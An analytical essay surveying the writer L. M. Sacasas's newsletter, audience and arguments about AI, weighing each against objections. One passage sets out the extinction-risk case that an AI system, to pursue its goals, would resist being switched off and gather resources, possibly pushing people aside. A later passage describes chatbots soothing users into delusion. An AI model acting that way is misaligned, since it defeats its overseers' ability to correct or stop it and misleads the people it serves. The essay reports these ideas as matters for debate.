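The latest reasonably supported subscriber figure is "over 34,000", from a copy of the newsletter's description that another website posted in 2024 under the title *The Convivial Society*. The figure doesn't separate paying subscribers from the rest.

Sacasas's best-known appearance before a wider audience was his interview with Ezra Klein about the forty-one questions. Ezra's Bookshelf, a site that collects the books recommended on Klein's podcast, dates the interview to August 3, 2021. The hosts of the podcast Lost Prophets describe Klein as an enthusiastic reader who got in touch because of the list. The notes for the episode, *41 Questions For The Technologies We Use, and That Use Us*, list six of Sacasas's essays, including "A Theory of Zoom Fatigue" and "The Analog City and the Digital City". The books Sacasas recommended included Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and Hannah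 Arendt's *The Human Condition*.

The interview also reached the humane technology movement, which Sacasas had criticized in 2018. Someone at the Dutch consumers' association told a member of the movement's online forum about it, and that member recommended it to the others in *Michael Sacasas: 41 Key Questions to Ask About Our Technology*. The number of listeners who signed up for the newsletter can't be determined without subscriber figures from before and after the interview.

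In 2024 Vox included Sacasas in its Future Perfect 50, a yearly list of people it credits with working toward a better future. He is turning the forty-one questions into a book for Avid Reader Press, *41 Questions: Technology and the Moral Life*, which is forthcoming as of late 2026.

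## What has Sacasas written about AI, and how well do the arguments hold?

Sacasas was writing about AI by 2015, but it became a main subject of the newsletter only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three consecutive issues in 2026 deal with it. He finds the term "AI" hard to use because it covers so many things. In *Do Not Resign From Life* he agrees with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that AI is a set of software techniques and services, so it makes little sense to ask what "AI" will do. He mostly writes about the idea of AI, including the hopes, fears, money and marketing that surround the software.

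### The religion of technology

Sacasas's oldest argument about AI comes from the historian David Noble, who published *The Religion of Technology* in 1997. Noble argued that Western technology and Christian faith grew up together, and that hopes of transcendence have driven inventors since about the year 1000. He meant this literally. His history runs from medieval monks through Francis Bacon to atomic weapons, the space program and AI. In the chapter on AI, he quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who called the brain a "meat machine", and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined mind spreading from the sun until the whole universe was thinking.

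Sacasas took up Noble's thesis in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), which The Hedgehog Review also ran. He was responding to Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor at Georgia Tech, who had suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "God" to see whether the meaning changed. Bogost thought that Enlightenment reason was turning into its opposite. Sacasas answered that the Enlightenment had kept the old religious hopes and renamed them, so that providence became progress, heaven became utopia, and grace became technology.

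He therefore calls the religion of technology a Christian heresy. It shares Christian hopes, such as the hope that a mind can outlive its body, but it is a heresy because it leaves out God's grace and the resurrection of the body, and treats human nature as something to redesign. He also calls it "(post-)Christian fan-fiction", in which engineers fulfill God's promises. He adds that only people who can afford this salvation would get it, and that it has no last judgment, so nobody has to answer for what they built.

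Noble's quotations show that some prominent researchers talked this way, but not how many others did, or that such hopes are the reason anyone funded the research. Sacasas argues that projects this large need a motive close to religious devotion, but he connects one of his own examples, the Moon landing, to the Cold War. If rivalry between states was enough reason to fund a Moon landing, rivalry and profit could be enough to fund AI.

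One reader complained that the essay cited twenty male thinkers and one woman. Sacasas apparently referred the reader to Noble's book, which has an appendix on technology and gender. Other scholars have also applied Noble's ideas to AI. An essay on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and secularism, describes AI as the latest chapter in the religion of technology and points to enthusiasts' passion for escaping the body.

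### Apocalyptic AI and the fear of superintelligence

Sacasas returned to Noble in *Apocalyptic AI* (2023), a numbered series of quotations and reflections. He writes there that AI is apocalyptic "in exactly one narrow sense". The Greek word behind "apocalypse" means to uncover, and he thinks AI is uncovering the end of the modern world without causing it.

In his account, modernity combined a commitment to the individual person with a drive to overcome human limits. He thinks the two are now coming into conflict, because the systems people built to overcome their limits have become hostile to people. Institutions turn to AI to preserve the old order through more efficiency, prediction and control. He later told Sam, who interviewed him for Connective Tissue, that AI is "a fundamentally conservative technology". He took this idea from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought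 computers had preserved bureaucracies that might otherwise have had to change. For example, an office that uses AI to process its forms doesn't have to reconsider how many it needs.

Sacasas attributes the fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the same history. In his account, modern thinkers pictured the ideal human being as a mind without a body, exerting rational control over the material world. He thinks the people most attached to this ideal now worry that an artificial mind of the same kind will overthrow humanity in pursuit of its own goals.

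This may explain why some people find the fear gripping, but it doesn't answer the technical case for extinction risk. That case is that developers can't reliably control what goals a system acquires in training, and that a system will usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it stays switched on and gains resources. A system much more capable than people might therefore push them aside for the sake of something trivial. These are claims about how software behaves, and their truth doesn't depend on how modern philosophers pictured the mind. Sacasas could challenge them by arguing that real intelligence needs a living body, but he doesn't in this essay.

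The sociologist Mark Carrigan was skeptical of the idea at first, but he wrote in *AI as modernity's last stand*, a short blog post from May 2023, that his mind kept "circling back to it". He applied it to what he called the mythology of existential risk, and suggested that losing control of AI stands in for the end of modernity. Calling the risk a mythology assumes that the fear is really about something else, which its defenders deny.

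Sacasas discussed the risk more directly in a podcast interview with the Christian magazine Plough (2023). He recalled a survey in which the median respondent put the chance of some grave harm from AI at about 10 percent, and called this alarmingly high. He repeated a question Ezra Klein had put to AI researchers, which was roughly why they don't stop if they believe this. He also suspected a publicity stunt, citing GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse and then, he said, released a few weeks later. OpenAI took about nine months to release the full model, so the example is weaker than he made it sound. He granted that some researchers truly believe in the danger.

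*Apocalyptic AI* also contains the beginnings of a better argument about risk. Sacasas quotes, without comment, an exchange from 1972 in which the philosopher Hans Jonas told Hannah Arendt that people don't know what is ultimately desirable for human beings, and so should at least abstain from bringing about ultimate situations. Arendt agreed. If creating a superintelligence would bring about such a situation, Jonas's argument is a reason not to build one, even for someone who finds the technical case uncertain.

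He returned to the heresy in a 2026 essay for Comment. In the opening, which RealClearReligion excerpted, he writes that both utopian hopes and apocalyptic fears make it harder to think clearly about AI. By his own summary, he looks for our humanity in the capacity to receive existence as a gift rather than in our capabilities. This adds a positive argument to his old criticism of AI's enthusiasts, and he developed it further in the newsletter.

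### Manufactured inevitability

The Borg Complex was about people who talk as if a technology is bound to win. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025), Sacasas turned to what companies and institutions do to make such predictions come true. He thought it curious that some people who are supposedly sure AI is inevitable still use their money and power to impose it. He called this manufactured inevitability, alluding to *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book about the news media.

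The phrase came to him when he read that Ohio State University was requiring students to use AI, and he wrote the essay after Purdue University made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. He pointed out that universities stand to receive substantial funding from AI companies. Much of the pressure is more ordinary, such as software updates that add AI features nobody asked for. He told Sam that when Gmail began offering to summarize his conversations and finish his sentences, he had to search through the settings to turn this off.

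In *Do Not Resign From Life* he added an example from The New Yorker about a sixth-grader's school Chromebook, which came with Google's Gemini installed. Prompts offer to help her write when she starts an essay and to help her visualize when she starts a slide show. She dismisses them, and more appear. This is worse than the Gmail case, because students use these laptops in every class and for homework, and a child can't easily choose a different one.

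Anyone can check this argument, because graduation requirements and default settings are public. It explains the pressure to adopt AI better than it explains why people adopt it. Sacasas told Plough that ChatGPT seemed to have gained users even faster than TikTok, and this was before universities began requiring AI. A commenter on The Convivial Society wrote that American doctors were quickly adopting AI scribes, which write notes on appointments, largely by choice because they hate the paperwork. The commenter expected the scribes to bring much closer surveillance of doctors. The doctors' adoption of scribes sounds more like Lewis Mumford's "magnificent bribe" than something imposed on them.

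Another commenter wondered whether inevitability might be more than rhetoric. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had suggested that devices may one day belong to people as inevitably as a shell belongs to a snail. Sacasas's remarks to Sam provide an answer. He accepts that nobody can undo a technology once it has been released, and cites the historian Thomas Hughes on "technological momentum", the observation that a system is flexible early on and hard to change once people have built infrastructure around it. A technology can therefore become very hard to avoid without ever having been inevitable, so objecting early matters a great deal.

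Sacasas asks for courage. He quotes Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and thought that people most often need courage in small matters, such as risking their careers. A third commenter doubted that individual acts of courage would add up to much. Many of the commenter's colleagues were reluctantly giving in, when a change in administration policy would have made it easier for them to act on their beliefs. If they worked together to get such changes, they would need less heroism. This seems right, and it fits Sacasas's point that some people have much more power over these decisions than others. One professor who refuses to teach AI competency may just get a bad review, but a united faculty might get the requirement dropped.

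### Demoralization and the kite

Sacasas's working thesis is that "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization". He argues that some people lose heart because they hand over to AI, often under pressure, activities that used to give them satisfaction and purpose, and that others lose heart without using AI at all. Marc Watkins, who writes about AI in universities, describes students who see their classmates use it for homework and begin to ask what the point of their own skills is.

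Sacasas relies mainly on Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University and once a difficult case for the Borg Complex. After two years of conversations about AI, Shirky began to hear professors speak of sadness, and he found it among students too. Sacasas accepts that the evidence is anecdotal and that there are surely exceptions. Most of it also comes from universities, where people practice skills to get good at them, so demoralization should be worst there. Someone who uses AI for expense reports may only feel relieved. A survey comparing students who use AI with classmates who don't could help separate the two explanations.

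Sacasas answers people demoralized by AI by comparing them to the swallow-tailed kite. People have built machines that fly faster and farther than the kite, but that is no reason for the kite to stop flying, because it never flew to prove that it was unique. In the same way, he argues, people should think, write and use their judgment because doing so makes them happy. He grants for the sake of argument that AI can think, reason and use language as people do, so advances in AI don't refute his argument, however large they are.

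The argument has other limits. A kite also flies to catch its food, and it would go hungry if aircraft took all the dragonflies. Translators and illustrators are in a similar position when clients switch to AI. Sacasas says he is mostly concerned with the psychological side, and calls people turning the machine against other people "a different problem". It also matters whether an activity's value is in doing it or in the result. He told Sam that he wouldn't answer a child's drawing of the living room by suggesting an image generator, and few parents would. But a patient wants the correct diagnosis, and won't accept a worse one just because making it is good for the doctor.

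One commenter called the essay defeatist and thought that the body, taste and experience make people irreplaceable. Sacasas would rather not rest human dignity on such a claim, because a machine might one day disprove it. But he doesn't entirely avoid such claims. At the end of the same issue, he calls the capacity to receive existence as a gift "distinct", which sounds like another claim of human uniqueness, although no test of a machine's abilities could settle it. He concedes in a note that asking what makes people happy already requires some account of what they are.

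### AI as our unconscious

In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* (June 2026), Sacasas asks which activities people can safely stop thinking about. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilization advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. Enthusiasts quote this to argue for handing mental work to machines. Sacasas points out that Whitehead was discussing mathematical notation, which people still have to learn. Athletes similarly drill a movement until it becomes automatic, which frees them to play well, but an athlete who had a machine do the drills would never learn to play. This is the clearest part of the essay and a useful test for any use of AI.

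He then compares AI to the unconscious in two ways. First, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, create a growing layer of activity that affects people but that no human judgment supervises. He knows that industrial systems were already opaque, but thinks AI comes closer to daily life and that people often start it themselves. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike the unconscious, can leave a written record of what it did, though the comparison still works if nobody has time to read the records.

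The second comparison is looser. The media theorist Gregory Ulmer called the internet a "prosthesis of our collective unconscious" because it stores the half-forgotten stories and images that formed its users. Ulmer hoped that people could now examine this material. Sacasas thinks chatbots, which learned from the same material, make that less likely. He calls the chatbot an "anti-therapist" that soothes its users and leads them away from self-knowledge. He suggests, with a "perhaps" and no evidence, that this may be the root of "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. His theory also doesn't account for chatbots' ability to point out flaws in somebody's argument.

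A former student of the philosopher Albert Borgmann, commenting on The Convivial Society, suggested a way to reconcile Whitehead with Arendt, who wanted people to think what they are doing. The commenter argued that if people think carefully about how they want to live and arrange their surroundings accordingly, good habits will need less thought. The commenter added that this requires some say over one's surroundings, and that AI companies are taking that say away.

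Sacasas doesn't argue in the essay for the title's claim that AI isn't conscious, and he had simply answered no when the question came up on the Plough podcast. The essay's argument depends little on this claim, because a conscious AI system that approves loans would still be making the decision without a human being's judgment.

### Is AI a tool?

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026), his most combative piece on AI, Sacasas argues that AI is an environment that changes even careful users while they believe they are in control. He rejects the view that AI is just a tool and all will be well if people use it wisely. He cites a reader at a company with 600,000 employees, who thought the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. He also cites a computer scientist who, over lunch, described subtle changes in his own judgment.

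He also cites Charley Johnson, who criticized the writer Steven Johnson's advice to treat AI as a researcher, tutor and editor. Steven Johnson recommends asking the model for counterarguments. Charley Johnson replied that people can accept a fluent objection as uncritically as the original claim. This is true, but it also applies to objections from a persuasive friend, and few people would stop asking their friends for objections for that reason.

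Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, disappointed Sacasas in its treatment of whether technology is neutral. The pope wrote that it isn't, because the people who design, finance, regulate and use a technology pass their own traits on to it. Sacasas sides with his friend Antón Barba-Kay, who objected that this is what people mean when they call technology neutral. The objection seems unfair to the pope, because if the people who design and finance a product shape its character, it isn't neutral by the time a user picks it up.

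As an alternative to wise use, Sacasas proposes training in perception, an idea he takes from Ivan Illich. Late in life, Illich decided that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems, which people can't step outside and control as they can a tool. He called for a new asceticism, by which he meant a disciplined recovery of the senses, and thought friendship depended on it.

A longtime reader of The Convivial Society pointed out a contradiction here. If the environment deforms even the most vigilant people, the reader asked, "then what can training do?" And if training teaches people what to refuse and when, it looks much like learning to use AI wisely. Sacasas seems not to have published a reply, but a note to the essay suggests one. In it, he recalls Pascal's criticism of the Stoics, who imagined that people can always do what they can do once. Staying alert through every conversation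 with a chatbot is exhausting, whereas a household rule against using one at dinner takes little effort once it is a habit. Training people in such habits would answer the objection, but only if Sacasas gives up the claim that everyone is damaged. He could still say that careful people change more than they notice, a claim that is easier to support with a few anecdotes.

Another reader planned to keep saying "tool" because the word deflates the claim that AI is a friend or a conscious mind. The same reader pointed out that a violin is a tool and trains its player's fingers and ear. Sacasas's old post about the hammer made a similar point, so he needn't give up the word. It is a good answer to a company that sells a chatbot as a companion, as "environment" is to someone who thinks AI doesn't change its users. "Environment" fits a chatbot that a person can close less well than it fits a university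 where everybody else is using one, because a student can't easily leave.

### Regulation and AI safety

Sacasas says little about how governments should regulate AI. He quotes Bryson's view that it is meaningless to look for a single solution to governing it, and adds no proposals of his own. He hasn't set out a position on licensing, safety testing or a pause in development, or engaged at length with technical AI safety research. In the essay on the unconscious, he quotes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who thinks that people who focus on superintelligence may miss a subtler danger, the transfer of civilization's workings from conscious supervision to unconscious processes. Even if Hoel is right, the danger from superintelligence remains.

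Some of this is deliberate. He told Sam that readers always ask for the practical application, and that he has accepted that he may not be the one to provide answers. He raises questions to slow down people's thinking, including his own. This is reasonable for an essayist, but it gives readers who accept his criticism little guidance on which laws to support.

Sacasas's most recent statement bearing on AI is a passage from Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*, which he posted without comment on September 5, 2026 (Sacasas, 2026). It describes how the growth of mass production can destroy a society, for example by forcing change too fast for law and custom to offer any guidance. Illich wrote that corporate endeavors which threaten society in this way "cannot be tolerated", whoever owns them, because no form of management can make such destruction serve a social purpose. The passage doesn't mention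 AI, but applied to AI companies, it would mean stopping some of their work altogether, which goes well beyond anything Sacasas himself has proposed.
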